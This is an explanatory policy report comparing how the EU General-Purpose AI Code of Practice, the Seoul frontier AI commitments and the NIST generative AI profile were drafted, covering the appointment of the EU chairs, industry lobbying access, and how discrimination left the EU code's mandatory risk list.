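# How drafting procedure shaped the technical content of voluntary frontier AI safety codes

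## What are these three texts, and what makes a provision strong?

Voluntary frontier AI safety codes describe how developers should test frontier models, limit severe risks and respond when something goes wrong. Frontier models are general-purpose models, able to perform a wide variety of tasks, that match or exceed the most advanced models of their day. Three prominent codes appeared within fourteen months. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments") at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The US standards agency NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "EU code") followed in July 2025.

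The three texts overlap in subject but differ widely in what a developer must do to follow them. Governments negotiated the Seoul commitments with companies, agency staff wrote the NIST profile using public comments, and independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU code. These different procedures may explain some of the differences in content, although the law behind each text may explain as much or more.

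### The EU code

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), describes a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Two of the code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, concern every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (a "provider"). The third, Safety and Security, matters most here. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", the EU's legal term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Every such provider's list of systemic risks includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The chapter, published in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI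 Models* (2025), runs to 40 pages and contains ten commitments, each divided into more detailed "measures", with a glossary and four appendices.

The AI Act, a binding EU law, underlies the code. Article 53 requires providers to document their models and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The Act states these duties in general terms, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail. It requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate these codes.

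Signing the code is one way for a provider to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the code creates no binding obligations of its own. The code's list of objectives also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A provider that declines to sign must show by some other means that it meets the same duties. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

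A provider that refuses the code must thus still meet the duties behind it. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Breaches can cost a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) expects providers that choose another route to face closer scrutiny, which would make the code the practical choice for most providers. Prović works at the AI Office, and so is well informed but has a stake in the matter.

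The number of companies the safety chapter covers is less certain. Prović reports that its drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, but the Act's initial test, which is based on the computing power used in training, would have captured about 33 models in mid-2025. The Commission's page lists 21 signatories of the full code, but many of them do not make such models, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of the chapter's reach.

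### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More organisations joined later. The UK government's publication page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions to the list on 7 February 2025.

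*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, is less than a thousand words long. It has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes": companies manage risks effectively, they are accountable, and they are open with outsiders. The most concrete promise was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The text lets companies decide which risks are severe, and it lets them change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly.

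No law backs these promises. A company that breaks one faces no fine, and the text gives no authority the job of checking, so only the company's reputation is at stake. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies do enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the same release and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Bengio later chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code's safety chapter.

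"Voluntary" here means that a company chooses whether to make a promise, and that only its own interests and public pressure hold it to that promise afterwards. Each promise is still attributed to a named company, so anyone can compare what the company said with what it did.

### The NIST profile

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, released a general guide to managing the risks of AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A "profile" applies that guide to one setting or technology. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to produce one for generative AI. NIST released this Generative AI Profile, numbered NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024 under the parent guide's name, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

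The profile covers far more than frontier safety. Its intended readers include any organisation that builds or uses generative AI, such as a hospital buying a chatbot. The twelve risks it names include easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but also false answers given with confidence, privacy breaches, biased output, environmental damage and the copying of protected works. It suggests actions for these risks in long tables, and runs to 53 pages before the references.

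The profile is narrower than the EU code in one respect, because it covers risks for which evidence already existed in 2024 and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. Its list of twelve risks has no entry for loss of control over a model, which is one of the four risks that every provider under the EU code's safety chapter must assess. Most of the profile addresses questions that the Seoul commitments barely touch, so a fair comparison has to focus on the passages about severe risk.

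Organisations do not sign a NIST profile. They may follow all, some or none of it, and according to the document, some suggestions will not suit every reader. They therefore cannot breach the profile as they could a promise, unless a contract or law makes its contents binding. NIST can also change its guidance when policy changes. It is revising the parent framework after the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

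### Evaluation, risk thresholds and incident reporting

Three kinds of provision allow the closest comparison.

An **evaluation** is a test, under controlled conditions, of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, developers ask a model to find security holes in software, or measure whether people complete a dangerous task better with its help. Many evaluations include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In an external evaluation, people independent of the developer run the tests.

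A **risk threshold** is a level of capability or risk at which the developer must act. A bridge operator, for example, may decide in advance the wind speed at which the bridge closes to lorries, so that nobody has to argue about it in a storm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, describes the most common form for AI models as a point at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The EU code calls its thresholds "systemic risk tiers", while the Seoul commitments refer to thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable". NIST suggests minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision on deployment, but these also cover a system's ordinary performance.

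**Incident reporting** means telling someone outside the company that a model has contributed to serious harm. Similarly, a restaurant whose guests fall ill reports it to the health authority, which can then trace the supplier and warn other kitchens. The EU code's safety chapter covers events such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. NIST quotes a wider definition of an AI incident, which includes violations of intellectual property rights and harms that build up over many small events, such as systematic discrimination.

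### Five points for judging strength

A provision is strong if it leaves the developer little room to do less than the drafters wanted. Five points help to judge this.

A provision's strength depends first on its verb. "Will" is more binding than "should", and "should" is more binding than "may consider". But grammar can mislead, as in NIST's entries, which open with commands such as "Establish" and "Devise" but are all listed under the heading "suggested actions".

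A provision is also stronger when the duty it sets is specific. AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments uses "as appropriate" four times without defining it. The EU code also uses "appropriate" often, but its glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That leaves room for judgement but gives a regulator a standard to hold the company to.

Timing matters because a duty that begins at release does nothing about harm during development. Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess risks before deployment, but they do so before and during training only "as appropriate". The EU code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, at a minimum, and lighter tests throughout the model's life.

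The fourth point is who outside the company checks its work. Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of approving it. Companies that made the Seoul commitments publish what they judge safe to publish and share further detail, as appropriate, with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

The last point is exceptions, which can undo the other four. The EU code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because stealing such a model would give a thief little new. But this exception also means that each powerful open release reduces the number of models the commitment protects.

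In an invented example, the weak version of a clause reads, "Developers should consider testing their models for dangerous capabilities, where appropriate." The strong version reads, "Before releasing a model, the developer will test whether it helps people without scientific training to plan a biological attack. An independent laboratory will repeat the test, and the regulator will receive both results at least ten days before release. The developer may omit the repeat test only if the model scores no higher than one that the laboratory has already tested."

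| Point | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "should consider" | "will" |
| Specificity | "dangerous capabilities", undefined | one named danger and one kind of user |
| Timing | none given | results due ten days before release |
| Outside check | none | a laboratory and the regulator |
| Exceptions | "where appropriate", as the developer sees it | one, which the laboratory's scores can confirm |

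The five points can't be added into a score, because a firm verb achieves little if the company alone decides whether the condition for acting has been met. Strength also differs from quality, since a strict clause can require a useless test and a loose one can allow a better method that nobody had thought of when it was drafted. Strength doesn't give a clause legal force either, so the strong clause above would bind nobody if it appeared in a NIST profile.

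### What would show that procedure changed a text?

The most direct evidence is a change between drafts that follows documented input, such as the removal of a clause after a company objected to it in writing. The EU code went through three drafts before the final version, and NIST's *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework* records a draft of 29 April 2024 that was open to public comment, so both allow this kind of comparison. The official page for the Seoul commitments shows no version earlier than the announcement. Even where drafts can be compared, a change that follows an objection may have had another cause. The drafters may have dropped the clause because their lawyers doubted it, or because other people objected in meetings that left no public record.

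Differences between texts written in different ways are a second source of evidence. If experts produced stricter testing rules than governments bargaining with companies did, the choice of drafters may be the reason. But these three texts also differ in legal basis, date, purpose and readership, and three cases are too few to separate so many possible causes. The texts are also not independent. Prović observes that the EU code builds directly on earlier international agreements, including the Seoul commitments, so a provision that appears in both may have been copied and is weak evidence of the effect of either procedure.

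The third kind of evidence comes from people who took part. They can describe closed meetings and abandoned proposals that no published draft reveals. But they also have positions to defend, and most saw only part of the process. The UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, for example, is mostly praise, much of it from executives of companies that had just signed. Participants' accounts deserve more weight when they name a specific clause and draft, because others can then check them against the published versions.

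## How were the drafters of the EU code chosen, and what could they decide?

The AI Act does not specify who should write a code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, and civil society, industry, academics and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not mention chairs. The AI Office therefore had to design most of the procedure itself in the summer of 2024, and it changed its plan before the work began.

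### From a provider-led plan to an open call

The AI Office first leaned towards a process centred on AI providers. Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission's rush to build codes of practice* reported that they would be "in the driver's seat" during drafting. In July 2024 several members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including Brando Benifei, who had helped to draft the AI Act, objected in a letter to the Commission. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) quotes their concern that the Commission meant to "initially involve only interested providers", who could then define the practices "on their own terms".

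*EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported on 11 July that Commissioner Thierry Breton had said participation would be based on an open call. The AI Office launched the call on 30 July, alongside a public consultation. ANSA (2024) described this as a turning point.

The accounts of the earlier plan come from critics and reporters. The strongest is from the law professor Martin Ebers, who wrote in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the AI Office planned to draft the code behind closed doors and then went to the opposite extreme. The timing suggests that the MEPs' letter influenced the office, but Bertuzzi had heard on 11 July that the call might come within a week, so the office may already have been preparing it.

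In their letter, the MEPs asked for wider participation, but ANSA's account of it mentions no request for independent drafters. That idea may have come from the EU's code on disinformation. Many reviewers thought the first version of that code, from 2018, committed companies to too little. The Commission then brought in civil society and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer write in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that the AI Office used this experience as a blueprint. Zenner had worked on the AI Act negotiations as head of office for the MEP Axel Voss.

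### The 13 appointments

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to apply as chairs or vice-chairs by 25 August. Applicants had to show expertise in the subject of at least one working group and the ability to do the job, for example by having moderated large discussions or combined many people's comments into one text. They also had to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The call did not weight these criteria, and the AI Office alone chose the chairs and vice-chairs. The Commission later said it had also sought geographical diversity and gender balance.

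Chairs were unpaid, although the call listed weekly commitments and intensive periods from September 2024 to April 2025. These terms probably reduced the pool of candidates. The independence rule excluded employees of AI companies, and unpaid work on this scale is easier for people who still receive a salary from a university or research institute, as almost all of those appointed did.

The AI Office announced the names on 30 September 2024, the day an online meeting opened the process. The table draws on the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*.

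| Group | Name and role | Field | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | human-centric AI | ELLIS Alicante Foundation, Spain |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | law | Goethe University Frankfurt, Germany |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | societal impact of AI models | Stanford University, US |
| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | law | University of Ottawa, Canada |
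| 2 | Matthias Samwald, chair | AI in science and medicine | Medical University of Vienna, Austria |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | standards for frontier AI | University of Oxford, UK |
| 2 | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | systems design | independent |
| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | deep learning | Université de Montréal, Canada |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | AI policy | KIRA Center, Germany |
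| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | AI research | University of Cambridge, UK |
| 4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | technology policy | Stanford University, US |
| 4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | AI regulation | Center for a New American Security, US |
| 4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | technical AI governance | Stanford University, US |

Eight of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs had their main listed affiliation outside the EU, including six of the nine in the three safety groups. But the Commission's list gives an EU country as the home of ten, so critics and defenders of the appointments could each cite a figure in support. The only lawyers, Peukert and Castets-Renard, worked on copyright. The safety groups therefore had none, although Schaake, who worked in one of them, had been an MEP for ten years.

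A week before the Commission announced the chairs, MEPs Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak asked how it was selecting them and how they could deliver an adequate code in so little time. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reported that the Commission had not replied when it published the names. A change in the Commission's leadership may have disrupted the process, according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*.

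Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that the MEPs also questioned the international expertise of the group leaders. The AI Office had not yet announced any names, so the MEPs were presumably concerned about the kind of people it would choose.

After the third draft appeared, Ebers objected that academics were leading the work although many had no legal training or experience of technical standardisation. The drafters' biographies support his point about law but only partly support his point about standards, because Ziosi studied standards for frontier AI. Researching standards is, however, different from writing them in a committee.

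The most detailed insider account of the process is an article Peukert published after the code was finished. He was responsible for the copyright rules, as Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* confirms. He therefore saw the terms of appointment and the AI Office's dealings with the chairs firsthand, but he did not draft the safety chapter. According to Peukert, every chair signed a declaration promising not to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after the code's publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

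### Four working groups for two articles of law

The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups before it had chosen anyone to lead them. Working Group 1 took the duties that apply to all providers under Article 53: documentation and copyright. The other three divided the duties that apply to models with systemic risk:

- Working Group 2 covered the list of systemic risks and the methods for assessing them, including evaluations and adversarial testing.
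- Working Group 3 covered technical safeguards, including protection against theft and intrusion.
- Working Group 4 covered companies' internal risk management, including how they track and report serious incidents.

Everything on this list falls under one article of the AI Act, Article 55. The call's stated reason for separate groups was to allow "focused discussions". The division also follows the usual order of risk management, in which an organisation identifies a danger, reduces it and assigns responsibility for it. Peukert argues that the structure had little support in the Act. It split Article 55 three ways, while Working Group 1 combined transparency and copyright, which have different aims and different exemptions for open-source models.

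The split affected provisions on evaluation, incident reporting and risk thresholds differently. Evaluation clearly fell to Working Group 2 and incident reporting to Working Group 4, but no group's mandate mentioned risk thresholds. A threshold links a test result to a safeguard and to a decision within the company, so all three safety groups presumably had to agree on how to draft one. This is an inference from the published mandates, because the chairs' discussions remain confidential.

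Under the original plan in the call, one chair would have "a central coordination role" and consolidate the drafts of all the groups. Zenner and Kutterer also expected such a post, but the AI Office never filled it. Peukert says this decision certainly contributed to the groups drifting apart.

The drafts mostly support Peukert's account. In the opening letter of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the chairs concede that they had spent their time mainly on refining individual commitments rather than making the parts fit together. By the third draft, transparency, copyright and safety each had a separate document, and the final version has three separately authored chapters.

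The three safety groups, by contrast, brought their work together. The first draft already placed their measures in one section, and the second added the list of systemic risks to it. The lack of a coordinator therefore seems to have harmed the links between the chapters more than the safety chapter itself, although the nine drafters in these groups must have spent some of their limited time on coordination.

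The separate chapters also allowed companies to sign selectively. The AI Act permits this only for providers whose models pose no systemic risk, who may limit themselves to the Article 53 duties. The Commission nevertheless accepted xAI's signature of the safety chapter alone, which the Act does not provide for. Peukert concludes that there are in effect three codes. This separation may have helped the safety chapter, because a company could reject the copyright rules without rejecting the safety rules.

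### Writing rules without consensus

The chairs' greatest power was that they could adopt a text that participants still objected to. Their main official task was to "synthesise" others' submissions. The call asked participants to look for common ground as a step towards consensus, but it didn't require a vote or a minimum level of agreement. The final code was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into effect convincingly. If these aims conflicted, the drafters had to choose between them.

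The chairs of the EU code had more freedom than the committees that write European standards. The AI Act relies for much of its detail on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. The convenor, who heads a standards working group, prepares drafts much as the chairs did but must also secure consensus, so a company with a firm objection can delay or weaken a clause. Peukert writes that the chairs could adopt rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected, "and this is what happened".

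He knows of no other EU instrument short of legislation for which the Commission handed the drafting to independent experts in this way. The companies concerned or their associations write the codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law and Digital Services Act. The companies may hire consultants, but they keep control of the text.

The chairs used this freedom in the third draft, which required providers to obtain an external assessment of systemic risks before placing a model on the market. Ebers objected that the Act requires testing but not independent outside assessors. A standards committee that included the affected companies might well have dropped the clause, or made it optional, before anyone outside saw it. The chairs could publish it and wait for the reaction. But being free to propose a strict clause did not guarantee that it would survive, and the example does not prove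 that a committee would have written a weaker one.

Ebers also questioned the legitimacy of this arrangement. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, whereas the code's drafters had only the brief terms of Article 56. He overstated the case when he wrote that the work went ahead without input from the European Parliament or oversight by the member states. The timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows a briefing for the AI Board on 10 December 2024, a meeting with the Parliament the next day, and later meetings between the chairs and a subgroup of the Board. Peukert writes that Parliament was consulted on every draft. Neither body could amend the text, though, and Peukert describes the Board's role as largely advisory, partly because it was set up only after the drafting had begun.

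### The decisions the chairs could not make

The chairs could finish a code but could not give it legal effect. For that, providers had to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board had to judge that it adequately covered the duties in the Act.

The Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts an existing law into effect. A committee of experts from the member states can block the act by qualified majority (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*).

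Lawyers disagreed about which of these steps were necessary. Ebers assumed that the code would take effect only through an implementing act. Peukert argues that a company can rely on the code once the AI Office and the Board have assessed it, and that general validity is a further step with stronger consequences. The Commission settled the practical question eight days after the code was issued, in guidelines that accept a code both bodies have found adequate. The AI Office and the Board published their assessments on 1 August 2025.

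The need for later approval limited what the chairs could usefully write. If no major company signed, the safety chapter would have little effect, and if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead. That possibility also put pressure on the companies, since the Commission's rules might have been more burdensome.

Peukert believes the final text already reflected the "red lines" of the companies and the Commission, because otherwise it could not have been signed and approved within three weeks. His inference is plausible, but it does not show which clauses the chairs softened in advance, or for whom. He also finds it unclear who is accountable for the result, because there was no formal vote and no single body controlled the drafting, the signing and the approval.

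### How the AI Office shaped the work

The Commission says the AI Office played a "pivotal role" in the process by coordinating, documenting and giving participants access to information. The office also made several decisions that affected the code's content.

The European AI Office wrote the questions for the consultation that fed into the first draft. Its *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) divides the questions on systemic risk into four topics: the types of risk, their assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. These topics match the mandates of the three safety groups. Respondents could also upload their own document, for which the office supplied a template with the same structure. The office received almost 430 submissions. The shared structure made them easier to sort, but it also meant respondents commented on the office's division of the subject before any chair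 had been appointed.

The office also prepared the starting point for the list of systemic risks, which Working Group 2 was to develop "based on a proposal by the AI Office". The list was one of the most consequential parts of the code because it determines which dangers a provider must assess.

During the drafting, the AI Office gave the chairs legal advice, sometimes together with other Commission departments. Most of that advice is confidential, but one piece was published in a box in the second draft. There the AI Office notes that the Act itself defines systemic risk, and that the chairs' thoughts on the term might belong in the office's own guidelines instead. Peukert sees this as a sign that opinions differed on how far the code should reach. None of the nine safety drafters was a lawyer, so the office's legal advice may have carried particular weight in the safety groups. This is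 an inference, however, and Peukert reports that the chairs did not always draft in a way the Commission welcomed.

The chairs never handled the summary of training content that Article 53 requires every provider to publish. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the matters for codes of practice, but the AI Office wrote the template itself, "in parallel and independently from the Code", according to the European Commission. Participants saw the Office's preliminary ideas once and could send written comments until 31 January 2025. Because the AI Office wrote it, the template binds all providers, including those that refuse to sign the code. The AI Office could therefore make a topic a fixed requirement instead of a voluntary commitment by keeping it from the independent drafters.

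The office also contracted two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. The call had described such support as logistical and administrative, including "consolidating inputs". In June 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that both consultancies had conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups' main evidence was that Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 and that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services.

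These ties would probably have disqualified an individual from serving as a chair. Whether the ties mattered depends on what the contractors did. Someone who condenses hundreds of comments can influence which objections the drafters notice, but the complaint, as Kroet reports it, does not identify any clause that changed.

### Is the chairs' earlier work visible in the first draft?

Several safety chairs had already worked on the questions the code would address. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while advising the British technology minister. Zacherl had helped build the institute's technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems. Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Anderljung had been deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI.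 The biographies show experience in evaluations and AI policy, but none mentions work on company safety frameworks.

The first draft, published in November 2024, required evaluations and asked each provider of a model with systemic risk to adopt a safety framework. The drafters' backgrounds likely had some influence on this, since Zacherl was in the group responsible for evaluations.

But the same provisions could also have come from existing materials, so different chairs might have produced a similar outline. Article 55 already required evaluations, the Seoul commitments already included safety frameworks, and the call required the drafters to take international approaches into account. The AI Office had also supplied the first list of risks.

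A testing method or definition would be better evidence if it appeared in a chair's earlier work and in the first draft, but not in the Act, the Seoul commitments or the submissions to the consultation. Even then, it would be hard to tell who proposed it, because the chairs signed the letter introducing the draft by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues as a group, and their confidentiality declarations cover the discussions in which they divided up the work.

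The drafters' training shows more clearly in the style of the later drafts. Peukert describes the third draft's copyright section, written by two law professors, as dense and legalistic. The safety section ran to 61 pages and included drawings, a glossary and summaries of changes. These differences suggest separate authors with different professional habits, but they are weak evidence of how strict each group wanted its rules to be.

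## Who could reach the EU drafters, and did access change the text?

All participants could send written comments to the chairs of the EU code and attend large online meetings. The chairs also held workshops for companies that provide general-purpose models, and met separately with member states and the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session in September 2024, too many for the chairs to have a proper conversation with each of them. Critics of the procedure objected mainly to how the AI Office decided who would have that opportunity.

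### Surveys, large meetings and workshops

Written comments were the channel open to most people. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the summer 2024 consultation, followed by 354 from participants on the first draft and 336 on the second. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked respondents what kind of organisation they represented, such as a model provider or a group of copyright holders, so the AI Office could sort the answers by interest. But the drafts give only totals, in which a reply from a company with a large legal team counts the same as one from a small charity.

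Fewer people seem to have responded to the third draft than to the second. In December 2025 Mateus Carvalho, who was researching public participation in EU policy, requested the feedback from the Commission through the website AsktheEU. His correspondence lists about 229 general feedback forms for the second draft and 158 for the third. Responses to a separate form for Working Group 2, which dealt with risk assessment, fell from about 150 to 107. Participants may have run out of time or decided that little could still change.

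The working groups met online, and the AI Office planned three meetings for each. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how the meetings worked. Participants submitted questions in advance on the platform Slido, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not type comments or unmute themselves. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

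This system helps a chair run a meeting of several hundred people, but it suits broad concerns better than technical ones. A precise objection to one testing clause will rarely win a popular vote, and the person who raised it can't respond if the answer misses the point. Participants also found it hard to organise votes because they did not know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

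Providers could attend these meetings and the workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first workshop for 23 October 2024, before the first draft appeared, and promised providers direct discussions with the chairs in all four drafting rounds. The chairs would ask questions, some based on the providers' consultation responses. A provider could thus explain why a test would not work and respond to the chairs' doubts.

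The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. To keep others informed, the AI Office promised to give all participants high-level minutes, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did. Carvalho's correspondence lists minutes of five workshops among the documents the Commission held.

Companies could reach the drafters indirectly by lobbying member states, which had meetings with the chairs. Google and Microsoft sent governments papers about the code. Google also met the Commission privately in January 2025. Civil society groups could lobby governments too, but many had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

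### The investigation of April 2025

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence on politics, published their investigation on 30 April 2025. They interviewed insiders, some anonymous, and obtained confidential lobbying papers. Their main conclusion was that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process and used them to weaken the code.

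The investigation found that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations as participants, but about 350 of them had no access to the provider workshops. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, which also had European developers such as Mistral. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

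The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's October 2024 notice, which offered providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Whether that amounts to favouring depends on whether the Commission had good reasons for the difference.

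The investigation also reported that two of the contractors supporting the AI Office, Wavestone and Intellera, had ties to technology companies, and that the third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and could help set the think tank's research priorities.

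According to the investigation's sources, the contractors collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Writing the summaries gave them some opportunity to influence the code, but the investigation gives no example of a summary that misrepresented a comment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that ties like the contractors' do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, and the other two contractors did not reply.

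Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the campaigners said the Commission had not responded to them when they went to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reports that the Commission's tender barred contractors with conflicting interests that might affect their work. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

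The Ombudsman does not appear to have published an outcome for the complaint about the consultants. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, and none concerns the consultants. One concerns the code, but it began with an MEP's complaint about how providers report energy consumption. The Ombudsman opened that inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The complaint about the consultants may still be pending, or the Ombudsman may have closed it without a full inquiry.

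### Were there good reasons to give providers more access?

Article 56(3) of the AI Act gives providers a larger role than civil society. The Commission relied on Article 56 when it announced the workshops, calling providers the code's main addressees. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society even though the Act did not require it.

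The chairs also had a practical need to know which clauses providers would accept, since only providers can sign the code. Providers also know things about their models that outsiders can't easily learn, such as how long an evaluation takes or when in training a new ability tends to appear. A drafter who has never run these evaluations inside a company could easily require something impossible, or something that sounds demanding but reveals little.

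At its January meeting with the Commission, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although nearly all the chairs were academics or researchers. Google was right about the numbers. Judging by the invitation list, somewhat more than 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were providers, or fewer than one in ten. But headcount mattered mainly for the votes on Slido, and providers could put a point to the chairs without relying on those votes.

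Providers also disagreed among themselves. In its *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and was on the workshop list, criticised the third draft for reducing transparency requirements. It thought this reduction would hurt smaller developers. It also objected to some of the risks the draft made mandatory. The workshops therefore did not give the chairs a single industry position, although the largest companies agreed on several points.

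These reasons justify separate workshops for providers, but they do not explain why other participants never received the minutes. Minutes without speakers' names would have protected confidential information while letting others challenge providers' claims about cost or feasibility. The chairs could also have met civil society groups before the third draft without reducing providers' access.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

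Large-scale illegal discrimination could occur if, for example, employers across Europe screened applicants with software built on the same biased model. This risk is a good test of whether access changed the code, because the companies' request and the successive drafts are all in writing. Its place in the code matters in practice because providers must assess every risk on the mandatory list but have much more discretion over whether other risks count as systemic.

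| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Risks outside the mandatory list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | one of six mandatory risks | signatories "may identify" more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | one of five mandatory risks | signatories "commit to considering" several named risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | moved to the optional list | "for potential consideration" |
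| Final code, July 2025 | not one of the four mandatory risks | signatories must look for risks to fundamental rights, among others |

Later accounts differ on when the list of risks was split into two levels. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already had a looser level, although Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split to the second draft. After six mandatory risks, the draft says that signatories may identify others, such as major accidents and large-scale privacy violations. The chairs also asked readers which risks to add to the main list, but not which to remove.

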